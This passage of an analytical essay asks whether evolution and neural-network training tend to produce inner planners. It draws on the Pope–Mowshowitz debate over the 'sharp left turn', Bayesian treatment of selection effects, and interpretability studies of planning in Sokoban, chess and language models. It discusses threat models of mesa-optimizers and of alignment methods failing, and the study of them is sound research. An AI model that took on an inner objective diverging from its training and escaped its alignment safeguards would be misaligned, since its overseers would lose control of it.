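The strength of the human case therefore depends on how probable human planning would have been if selection had no general tendency to produce planners. Quintin Pope and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI, have debated a closely related question while discussing the "sharp left turn". This is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable in many fields and the methods for keeping them aligned stop working. Soares and others had argued that human evolution included a similar jump.

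Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human jump had causes specific to evolution, chiefly that culture let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing it when they died. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. The explosions are no reason to think that cars in general tend to explode, since a car with landmines on its wheels would explode either way.

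Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, and Pope restated the argument as a comparison of probabilities. If the human jump was almost certain given that general features of optimization cause such jumps, and almost impossible given that they don't, it would be very strong evidence that they do. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because the causes peculiar to evolution were enough to produce it. The ratio of the two probabilities would then be about 1, and the jump would be almost no evidence for either hypothesis.

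Pope's argument can be restated for planners, though Pope was not discussing how often they arise. One hypothesis is that selection for general competence tends to produce planners in any kind of system. The other is that selection has no such tendency, and human planning came from something peculiar to animals or to our ancestors. For example, animals that travel between scattered food sources have to choose routes, and a brain that can represent routes might easily come to represent other actions. If foraging this way was bound to make our ancestors planners, human planning is no evidence of a general tendency.

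There are many possibilities between "bound to" and "almost impossible". Let c be the chance that the peculiar causes would have produced planning by themselves, and g the chance that a general tendency would have done so, if there is one. If the two act independently, the ratio is

[1 − (1 − c)(1 − g)] ÷ c = 1 + g(1 − c)/c

With g at 0.9, the ratio is about 90 if c is 0.01, 9 if c is 0.1, 1.9 if c is 0.5, and 1.1 if c is 0.9. Finding a peculiar cause that helped therefore doesn't make the human case worthless unless that cause made planning nearly inevitable.

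It is hard to believe that a cause shared by many lineages made planning nearly inevitable. A huge number of animal species travel in search of food, yet planning seems to have evolved only one to three times. If choosing routes made planning nearly inevitable, planning should have evolved much more often, unless the route sequences in rats' brains already count as planning or biologists have missed most of the species that plan. A cause found only in our ancestors could still have made planning inevitable for them, but someone would have to identify it. Pope could point to culture as the cause of the jump in capability, but neither writer proposed an equivalent for planning, which was not their subject.

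Mowshowitz defends the human case by imagining that civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains instead of a jump, and that people had consciously tried to spread their genes. Mowshowitz writes that it would then "seem crazy not to change our beliefs" about AI. Since the opposite outcome would have changed our beliefs, the actual outcome must be evidence too.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Before learning an outcome, a person's probability for a hypothesis must equal the average of the probabilities they might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one outcome would lower the probability, the other must raise it, but only by a little if everyone expected that outcome.

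Learning that humans plan can barely change our beliefs, even if learning that they do not would change them drastically. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that selection has a general tendency to produce planners, and that the probability of humans planning is 99.9 percent with the tendency and 99 percent without it. Learning that humans do not plan would lower our 50 percent to about 9 percent, but learning that they do raises it only to about 50.2 percent.

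Pope answered that Mowshowitz's imagined world was close to impossible. It would contradict nearly all of Pope's models of how optimization processes gain capabilities, and Pope's expectations about AI would then depend on whatever models replaced them. This fits Pope's view that the actual outcome was almost certain under both hypotheses. Mowshowitz accepted that an inevitable outcome would not be evidence, but added that the causes were not obvious to most people before they looked at the result.

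I think Mowshowitz's last point is the more important one for planning, because an explanation invented after the fact will nearly always make the fact look inevitable. The probability in the ratio should be the one we would have given beforehand. Suppose that before looking at humans, we would have given a 10 percent chance that some peculiar cause made planning inevitable in our lineage, and that planning otherwise had a 1 percent chance. The rival then gave the case a probability of

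0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11

Compared with a general tendency that gave it 0.9, the ratio is about 8.

If other evidence had already shown that the peculiar cause was present and sufficient, both hypotheses would make human planning nearly certain, and the ratio would fall to 1. We have other evidence that people pass on knowledge through culture, which helps Pope's argument about the jump in capability, but we have no comparable evidence of a cause that made planning inevitable.

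Mowshowitz also objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since their causes rarely match those of the new case. Pope replied that most pairs of facts are no evidence about each other, such as the dust on a pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. But evolution and training have more in common than those two do, since both select systems by performance. How strongly this similarity supports inferring from evolution to training is a separate question from how probable human planning was. Pope accepted that evolution shows human-level general intelligence to be possible, which is close to the existence claim.

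### Choosing a case because it succeeded

All these ratios assume that the human lineage was chosen at random, but writers such as Hubinger discuss humans because selection made them highly intelligent. That is a good reason to study them, but it means choosing the case by its outcome.

Suppose that writers would have cited any lineage that had produced a planner. They would then have learned only that at least one of N lineages succeeded. If each succeeds independently at rate p, the probability of that is

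1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 lineages has a 0.9 chance of success, at least one success is practically certain. With a 0.01 chance each, the probability of at least one is still 0.99996. The likelihood ratio is about 1.00004, so seeing at least one success would raise a 10 percent credence in the higher rate to only 10.0004 percent.

The table shows how the ratio in favour of a rate of 0.9 shrinks when writers could have cited more lineages.

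| Lineages that writers could have cited | Rival rate of 0.1 | Rival rate of 0.01 | Rival rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1.00003 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00004 | 11 |

A success picked from N lineages because it succeeded is still strong evidence against rates far below 1 in N. If the rate were one in a million, the chance of finding any planner among 1,000 lineages would be only about 1 in 1,000. But we can't use the success to distinguish a rate of 1 percent from a rate of 90 percent.

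N is hard to estimate because it is the number of lineages that writers would have been ready to cite, which may be much smaller than the number that exist. If they would have noticed planning in only ten lineages, the evidence still counts against a rival rate of 0.01 by about 10 to 1.

Choosing a case by its outcome also removes a safeguard against misleading evidence. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes a "universal bound" on how often data mislead us about a true hypothesis. For example, a likelihood ratio of 20 or more against a true hypothesis turns up at most 1 time in 20, even if researchers check the ratio after every observation and stop as soon as it looks strong. The bound would therefore also hold for biologists who tested one lineage after another and stopped whenever they liked, provided they counted every lineage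 they tested.

The bound fails if researchers use the wrong model of how the data arose, as happens when someone treats a chosen success as a fair draw. If the true rate is 0.01, a fair draw will produce a ratio of 90 in favour of a rate of 0.9 only 1 time in 100. But someone who searches 1,000 lineages for a planner and treats the one they find as a fair draw will get that ratio almost every time.

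Using the whole record solves this problem. Suppose biologists examine ten independent lineages and find one planner. The probability of that result is

10 × p × (1 − p)⁹

This probability is about 0.39 if the rate is 0.1, but only about 9 in a billion if the rate is 0.9. The full evidence favours the lower rate by about 43 million to 1, although the success alone would favour the higher rate by 9 to 1. Real records are much less clear, but a calculation that uses only the success leaves out most of the evidence about the rate.

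### Reasoners always descend from planners

Even a writer who tried to choose cases fairly would have a problem with the human case. Comparing hypotheses about planning probably takes a planner, so anyone who does it will find that their own lineage produced one, even if selection produces planners only once in a trillion cases. This effect, called observer selection, also weakens the counterfactual argument when we apply it to planning, because humans who had not evolved planning could not have drawn the lesson. Mowshowitz's original example avoids this problem, since people in a slowly developing civilization could still have reasoned about AI.

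In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined observer selection for human-level intelligence, which requires more than planning. They compared two hypotheses: that such intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and that it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Under either hypothesis, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution managed to produce it. Philosophers still dispute how people should reason about the fact that they exist, and the answer determines whether a civilization's existence is evidence for the first hypothesis.

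Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers who actually exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 percent of people are. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as probable as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

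Under SSA, if the group consists of evolved reasoners, all of them will find planners in their ancestry whatever the rate is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and human planning is no evidence about the rate. Under SIA, a higher rate gains probability because it leads to more reasoners. If a rate of 0.9 leads to nine times as many reasoners as a rate of 0.1, the ratio is 9, the same as for a fair draw.

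But the number of reasoning species may not rise in proportion to the rate. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have driven many species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool-user, which may prevent other species from reaching human-level intelligence. If the first reasoning species on each planet always prevents others from evolving, no planet has more than one. On planets with many lineages, a rate of 0.1 could then produce almost as many reasoning species as a rate of 0.9, and the ratio would fall back towards 1 even under SIA.

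Many people also find SIA's consequences hard to accept. It favours the easy evolution of intelligence so strongly that other evidence hardly matters. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, someone who uses SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. SIA also implies with certainty that there are infinitely many observers like us, if we gave that any positive probability beforehand. Someone who rejects SIA for these reasons and uses SSA should not count the mere fact that humans plan as evidence for a high rate.

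Observer selection can also hide how difficult a step was, even if we know how long it took. Shulman and Bostrom use Robin Hanson's example of someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. We hear about the attempt only if all five open in time. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes a million years, because both must have opened within the hour. Similarly, knowing exactly how long our ancestors took to evolve planning might not let us tell an unlikely step from an almost impossible one.

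### Why octopuses and crows are better evidence

People could have evolved whether or not any octopus or crow planned, so planning in these animals can be evidence about the rate even under SSA. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. Suppose it evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours, and we consider the two equally likely. Finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, because observers can exist without echolocation. Shulman draws the same contrast between sonar and intelligence in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*.

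Octopuses are especially useful evidence because they evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from humans. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system.

Observer selection could still hide luck in anything we share with these animals. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which a common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure feature of the ancestor we share with octopuses may have been essential to later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. Crows may also share some later luck with us. If the extinction of most dinosaurs let both birds and mammals evolve more complex brains, planning in crows and in humans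 may depend on the same asteroid. Octopuses live in the sea, so they may have depended on it less.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human-level intelligence. This matters a lot for forecasting human-level AI, but less for counting inner planners, because a crow that compares possible actions is an inner planner even if its kind of brain could never scale up.

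Shulman thinks the evolutionary data provide evidence under SSA, but that the likelihood ratios "are not extreme" and the answer depends on prior beliefs. He is writing about intelligence, but his judgement seems right for planning too, especially because biologists chose to test crows partly for their reputation for cleverness. If biologists would have reported a planner in any of 50 lineages, finding at least one favours a rate of 0.9 per lineage over 0.01 by only about 2.5 to 1.

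Biologists could get stronger evidence by choosing a lineage for the conditions it faced, before anyone knew whether its members could plan. If the animals then passed a test that only planners can pass, the result would favour a rate of 0.9 over a rate of 0.01 by the full 90 to 1. If they turned out not to plan, the result would favour the lower rate by about 10 to 1.

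## Discounting for the differences between evolution and training

Doctors can learn about people from a drug trial in mice only to the extent that the drug acts on something mice and people have in common. Likewise, planning in crows and people is evidence about neural networks if it evolved for a reason that also applies to gradient descent, but not if the reason was specific to genes and brains.

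Evolution and training do seem to share some of the causes that could produce inner planners. In the toy model in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, search is favored when situations are varied enough, and nothing in the model depends on genes. Both processes also improve a system by small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can keep a process from ever reaching a planner, because a search routine may need many of its parts in place before it improves performance at all. Natural selection got past this obstacle at least once, but it did so through small changes to genomes. Gradient descent makes small changes to a network's weights instead, and the existence of a gradual route to a planner through genomes is little evidence that there is one through weights.

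### Which way each difference pushes

Natural selection can change only an animal's DNA, which directs the growth of a brain that does much of its learning after birth. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at about 750 megabytes and note that much of it is repetitive. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

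Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an "information funnel" and suspect that it favours planners, because search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a list of every turn through one long maze takes up a lot of space, while a routine that can find a path through any maze is fairly short. A process with little space might therefore arrive at the general routine even if there is only ever one maze to solve. Gradient descent has far more space, so this difference makes inner planners less likely in networks.

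Training still puts pressure on a model to compress, though. Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits per training token (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate it can't have memorized most of its 15 trillion tokens, so general routines must have been useful to it too, although they needn't have been search routines.

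Nearly everything an animal learns also disappears when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and almost all of them are lost. Many young animals learn from their parents, but selection still has to produce newborns that can work most things out for themselves. Gradient descent keeps what it has built into the network, so it can accumulate a huge stock of ready-made responses. That probably makes planners less likely in training too. The effect is uncertain because a newborn might manage with a good learning algorithm and no planning, like the simulated animals in Lind's model.

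Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection can also try out entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed architecture. Training therefore can't produce search if the architecture can't support it.

But language models are trained on text by people who plan, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to make planners more likely. A network that predicts people well may have to represent how they choose, and could use the same computation to make its own choices. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. This is a good argument that a model needn't share the feelings and values of the people it predicts, but a weaker argument that it needn't plan. To continue a chess player's analysis of an unfamiliar position, a model needs the move that the analysis leads to,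 and it may be able to find that move only by working it out. In familiar positions, it can copy a plan that someone else has already made.

If a network learned to plan from human text, its planning comes from ours, much as planning in chimpanzees and gorillas may come from one ancestor. The network would not count as a fully independent case, so it would be weaker evidence that selection for general competence tends to produce planners on its own.

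Networks can also take only a limited number of steps in sequence. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must follow one another, so Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that it can take only about 500 successive steps before it has to produce a token. It does billions of operations in parallel, but a search that needs more successive steps than that can't finish before the token is produced. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to make planners less likely, because such limits favor preparing answers in advance, during training.

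A model that writes out its reasoning can get around this limit by reading its own earlier tokens. If it writes 10,000 tokens before answering, it can take up to 5 million steps in a row. Hubinger and colleagues expected that an ability like this, to save and reuse intermediate results, would favour planners. However, the limit still applies during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text.

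In a network that answers immediately, most of the differences make a planner less likely than we would expect from evolution. Human text and written reasoning make a planner more likely, and they might outweigh the other differences in a model trained to reason at length. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects.

### Does training resemble evolution or learning?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare gradient descent to the learning a brain does during life. Both change the connections that determine behaviour, while natural selection affects behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal has learned. They liken evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, so it is unsurprising that the network's quirks are hard to predict from the outer objective.

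They argue that direct training gives fairly predictable goals, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This could be true whether planners are common or rare, since a network could predictably acquire either a habit or a routine for making plans.

Pope shares their view of evolution and says that, to recreate the conditions behind the human jump in capability, developers would have to create an obvious inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times the optimization power of the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried much milder arrangements. In one method that Pope describes, an inner learning loop used 10 to 40 times more computation, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation. This result casts doubt on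 whether an inner loop always improves performance enough to justify its computation. It is only indirect evidence about planners, because people designed that loop and it did learning, not planning.

In a later discussion of Pope's post, one reader asked whether models trained to reason at length make the comparison with evolution relevant again, since very long reasoning on hard problems comes close to meeting Pope's conditions. Another reader answered that training can use everything the model wrote before its answer, whereas animals can't pass on their experiences through their genes. The model also doesn't start again from nothing after each attempt.

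Long reasoning makes training more like evolution in one respect, because the system does a lot of computation between one outer adjustment and the next, which leaves room for search. But training still adjusts the weights directly and still keeps what it has built. Long reasoning is therefore a good reason to expect more planners, but it gives much weaker support for using evolution to estimate how many.

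Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares training to evolution, and compares in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from its prompt, to what a person learns in life. Buckman points out that people can learn a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, while gradient descent needs a large dataset. Training can also wreck one skill while teaching another, which rarely happens to people. And a model's two separate phases, training and use, match evolution and life better than they match anything within a life.

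Buckman adds that under a few assumptions evolution follows the gradient of fitness. A simple case shows how. Suppose a trait varies around its average with variance V, offspring inherit it in full, and fitness rises by s for each unit of the trait. If the average fitness is W, selection moves the average of the trait in one generation by

V × s ÷ W

Gradient descent moves a weight by the slope of its score multiplied by a number called the learning rate. In evolution, V ÷ W, the trait's variance divided by average fitness, corresponds to the learning rate. With a variance of 4, an average fitness of 1 and a slope of 0.01, the trait moves by 0.04.

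This equation shows that the two processes can move in the same direction, but they would still be changing different things. Computer scientists can separate the effect of the process from the effect of what it changes, because they sometimes train networks with genetic algorithms, which copy the best performers and add random changes to their weights. Genetic algorithms select, as evolution does, but they act directly on the weights, with no genome in between. Midler and Vazquez (2026) contrast this kind of training with a model in which evolution sets only a network's starting point and learning does the rest. If the genome is what favours planners, a genetic algorithm should produce them about as often as gradient descent does, and less often than evolution.

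Buckman concedes that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could store, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. This suggests that training stores in the weights much of what a person would have to learn after birth.

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. His reason is that models start from random weights and need trillions of tokens, while people start with a brain already wired up and never see that many words. He says the same of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

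The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that pre-training is a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system a lot of built-in ability. Patel objected that DNA is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must have supplied an algorithm for acquiring it. Karpathy replied that during pre-training a model both absorbs facts and develops internal algorithms for things like in-context learning. The algorithms matter more to the question of planners, because if training can produce a learning algorithm that nobody designed, it might produce a search algorithm too.

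Steve Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, rejects the comparison for another reason in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). The comparison holds only if an outer algorithm finds an inner one, does most of the design work, and produces an inner algorithm that is intelligent without further help. Byrnes doubts that all three will be true of AGI. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of machines. Automated search is best at designing things that are complicated but need little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, work by a few simple principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

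Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and a human life to a training run. If that comparison is right, advanced AI may well plan, but mainly because people built planning into it, and the rate at which selection produces planners would hardly matter. Language models fit the comparison only partly, because people wrote the training code but in-context learning emerged from training. Byrnes grants that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was in a sense a learning algorithm found by automated search, but doubts that its kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

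### Can values differ while planning recurs?

When Yudkowsky and Soares discuss values, they stress the differences between evolution and training. They write that rerunning evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results, and that changing the optimizer would alter the results further. In their account, genuine friendship was a simple way for a small genome to make animals that looked like good friends, but a network with room for countless conversational patterns has many other ways to seem friendly. They still expect planning to recur because it is so useful.

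The two views are compatible if planning has few substitutes. Many different values could produce the same friendly behaviour during training, so the details of training would determine which values arose. But a hard, unfamiliar problem may leave no good alternative to comparing possible actions, in which case those details would matter less. Similarly, the wings of insects, birds and bats are very different, but all of them produce lift.

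But the size of the genome may affect planning as well as values. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use it to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow. Their "wild guess" was that gradient descent had filled those models with an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns and some deeper structures, and that the models could plan about as well as a beaver building a dam. On their account, a process with plenty of room for patterns relied less on deep thinking, at least at first. They expected the gap to close eventually, and already found the models of 2025 somewhat less shallow.

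They can hold these views consistently, but doing so limits their use of the human case. They are confident that planning will recur because it is useful, so that confidence belongs in the prior. Human evolution adds to that confidence only if the narrow genome was not an important cause of human planning. Someone who uses the genome to explain why networks differ from us can't also give human planning full weight as evidence about networks.

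### Billions of lifetimes

Pope thinks human learning is much better evidence than human evolution about how values form, partly because there are billions of learners and only one species. This argument is somewhat persuasive for values, since people with different upbringings often end up wanting different things.

For planning it has much less, because billions of people are nowhere near billions of independent cases. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. If each pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

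n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, eight billion people are worth 100 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 2. People share about 99.9 percent of their DNA and have brains of the same basic design. If that design leads one healthy person to plan, it will lead nearly all of them to, so the correlation should be high and the billions may amount to little more than one case.

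It is also unclear whether a human life counts as a trial of whether learning produces a planner. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the neocortex runs an inborn learning algorithm that already chooses actions with foresight. If this model is right, a baby starts life with the machinery for planning and learns what to plan about. The equivalent in AI is a network that engineers have built search into, which can't show how often training produces search by itself.

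If we compare training to lifetimes of learning, we should include the lifetimes of other animals too. Many animals learn throughout their lives but have shown no sign of planning, although biologists have tested few of them. Whether learning leads to planning presumably depends on the kind of brain an animal inherits, and animals of the same lineage inherit similar brains. We should therefore still count lineages, which gives the same one to three origins of planning.

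### Calculating the discount

The dispute over how far training resembles evolution can be reduced to a single number, the transfer weight w. It is the probability that natural selection and network training produce planners at the same rate, so that evidence about one counts fully for the other. With probability 1 − w, the two rates are independent and the evolutionary evidence has no bearing on training. If we start with the same prior for both rates, then

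estimate for training = w × (estimate for evolution after the human case) + (1 − w) × (starting estimate)

Suppose w is 0.2. With a uniform prior, one success raises the estimate for evolution from 50 to 67 percent. The estimate for training becomes 0.2 × 67 + 0.8 × 50, or about 53 percent. With the 1 percent prior of strength 10, the estimate for evolution rises to 10 percent, and the estimate for training becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 percent.

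| Prior | No transfer (w = 0) | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | Full transfer (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| 1 percent, strength 1 | 1% | 11% | 26% | About 50% |
| 1 percent, strength 10 | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1 percent, strength 100 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2% |

These figures treat the human case as a fair draw, so they are upper limits for anyone who thinks that observer selection weakens it.

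The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. Someone persuaded by Pope might choose 0.05, and someone persuaded by Buckman might choose 0.6. With the prior of strength 10, these give estimates of about 1.5 and 6.4 percent. The estimates vary more in the w = 0.2 column, where changing only the strength of the 1 percent prior moves them from 1.2 to 11 percent. So people who argue about whether training is like evolution may disagree more because of their priors than because of the comparison.

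The human case can't help anyone choose w, the probability that training has the same rate as evolution. Similarly, flipping one coin gives information about its bias, but can't show whether a second coin has the same bias. The uniform prior gives human planning a probability of one half whether or not the two rates match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and w stays at 0.2. More successes or failures in animals would also leave w unchanged, because they too are evidence only about evolution's rate.

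To learn about w, the probability that evolution and training produce planners at the same rate, we have to observe what training produces. Suppose researchers examined one network trained for general competence and found a planner. With a uniform prior on each rate, the probability that both processes produce a planner is 1/3 if they share a rate and 1/4 if their rates are independent. The ratio of 4/3 raises w from 20 to 25 percent. If the researchers found no planner, the probabilities of a planner from evolution but not from training would be 1/6 and 1/4, and w would fall to about 14 percent.

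The model is crude because it treats the two rates as either identical or unrelated, when they could easily be related without being equal. For example, a wide channel for storing patterns might halve the rate without removing the other causes of planning. The model also doesn't account for whether the differences make planners more or less likely. Someone who thinks they mostly make planners less likely can use a lower estimate for training in the case where the rates are independent. If that estimate is 30 percent and the prior for evolution is uniform, the human case raises the overall estimate for training from 34 to about 37 percent. The increase is the same 3.3 points as before, because it depends only on w and on how far the estimate for evolution moves.

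Even perfect knowledge of evolution would tell us little about training, because w limits how much it can raise the estimate. Counting corvids as a second success would raise the estimate for training from 2.8 to about 4.3 percent under the prior of strength 10. If biologists proved that natural selection for general competence always produces planners, the estimate would rise only to 20.8 percent with a w of 0.2, and only evidence from networks themselves could raise it further.

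## Combining the case with evidence from trained networks

Researchers can now look for planning inside trained networks, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that this direct evidence leaves the comparison with evolution almost no role. Its author accepts using past wars to forecast deaths in the next one, but finds it absurd to argue that the Russo-Ukrainian war has caused fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. Almost any direct evidence about that war would far outweigh the general record. The author thinks broad analogies may have been a reasonable part of a guess about AI in 2005, but that even poor evidence about actual AI systems is now better.

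A footnote gives an example of how generalising from animals to AI can go wrong. In 2015, the author expected any AI that behaved intelligently to have easily observed goals, because intelligent and goal-directed behaviour always seemed to go together in animals. Later, conversational AI could talk about as intelligently as most people while showing little or no goal-directed behaviour. The footnote is about goals, but planning and intelligence might not always occur together in machines either.

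One commenter replied that evolution was never the whole argument. The general argument is that we can't infer from a network's high score how it achieves that score or how it will behave in new situations. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this, and perhaps the central example. That is a fair defence of mentioning evolution, but the general argument is, if anything, a reason to look inside the networks, and it gives no reason to expect planners to be common.

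The comparison with war also goes a little too far. A casualty report is about the war in question, while a study of one network is direct evidence only about that network. When we use studies of existing networks to predict how a system that nobody has built yet will behave, they are more like records of recent wars used to forecast the next one. They deserve more weight than the evidence from human evolution, but they don't make that evidence worthless.

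### Planning in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no planner or model for predicting the results of its moves. However, it ran its three layers three times before each move, and other researchers had already noticed that networks of this design solved more puzzles with extra time.

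Bush and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes could predict which way the network would later push a box off it. Across the board, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate.

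A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers edited the network's activity to see if its behaviour changed. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and made edits that favoured the long one. With edits to the last layer, the network walked the long way 98.8 percent of the time and pushed a box the long way 80.6 percent of the time. With random edits of similar size, the figures were only 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

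The network therefore has a plan and acts on it, but an inner planner also has to choose among alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which studied a network of the same design. They could read its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy, but could not find where it stored a value for each competing plan. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine to solve the puzzle. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

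Several of the same researchers later worked out much of the algorithm from the weights (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They found that the network stores its routes in grids of numbers, with separate grids for different directions. A high number on a square means a box there will go that way. Some weights extend the routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route take its place.

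When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within a couple of steps, but both stayed active after the researchers cut the connections between the two directions. When the researchers erased what the network had stored in its 59 route grids, its success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5 percent. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

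They call the network a mesa-optimizer, which seems right. It builds alternative routes, drops those that fail and chooses one, so it searches over plans in the sense used here. Its internal standard is crude, though. It selects short routes only because they usually connect a box to a target first, and its route grids do not record route length.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a human-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network alone as it chose a move from a single pass over the board. They wanted to know whether it represented the move it would make after the opponent's reply.

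A probe identified that later move's destination square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. The researchers then replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the destination square typically lowered the odds of the correct move enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The effect was much smaller for most other squares.

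Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compared different lines of play, so they had evidence of look-ahead but not of search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. This is closer to search, but a network could consider several sequences without choosing its move by comparing where they lead.

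The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move it preferred at each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it found the right move partway through, then switched to another, usually quieter one. Its look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When they steered its activity away from caution, it solved 71.7 percent of them. A person who works out a winning sacrifice but is too cautious to play it has still planned, so this result doesn't rule the network out as a planner, but it does mean that finding a planning mechanism isn't enough to predict what a network will do.

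A bigger problem for our purposes is that the network was trained to match the moves favoured by a search program that used an earlier network. It may therefore look ahead because it learned to imitate a program that does. That makes it weaker evidence that selection produces planners on its own.

### Rhymes in language models

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes one example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both and activated "green" instead, the final word changed, but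 only if they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, activating a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, so the model was writing towards a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. "Limited" is right because nobody showed that the model compared the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to. It may have selected the word that goes best with carrots without comparing them. The team also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their tools may have missed some.

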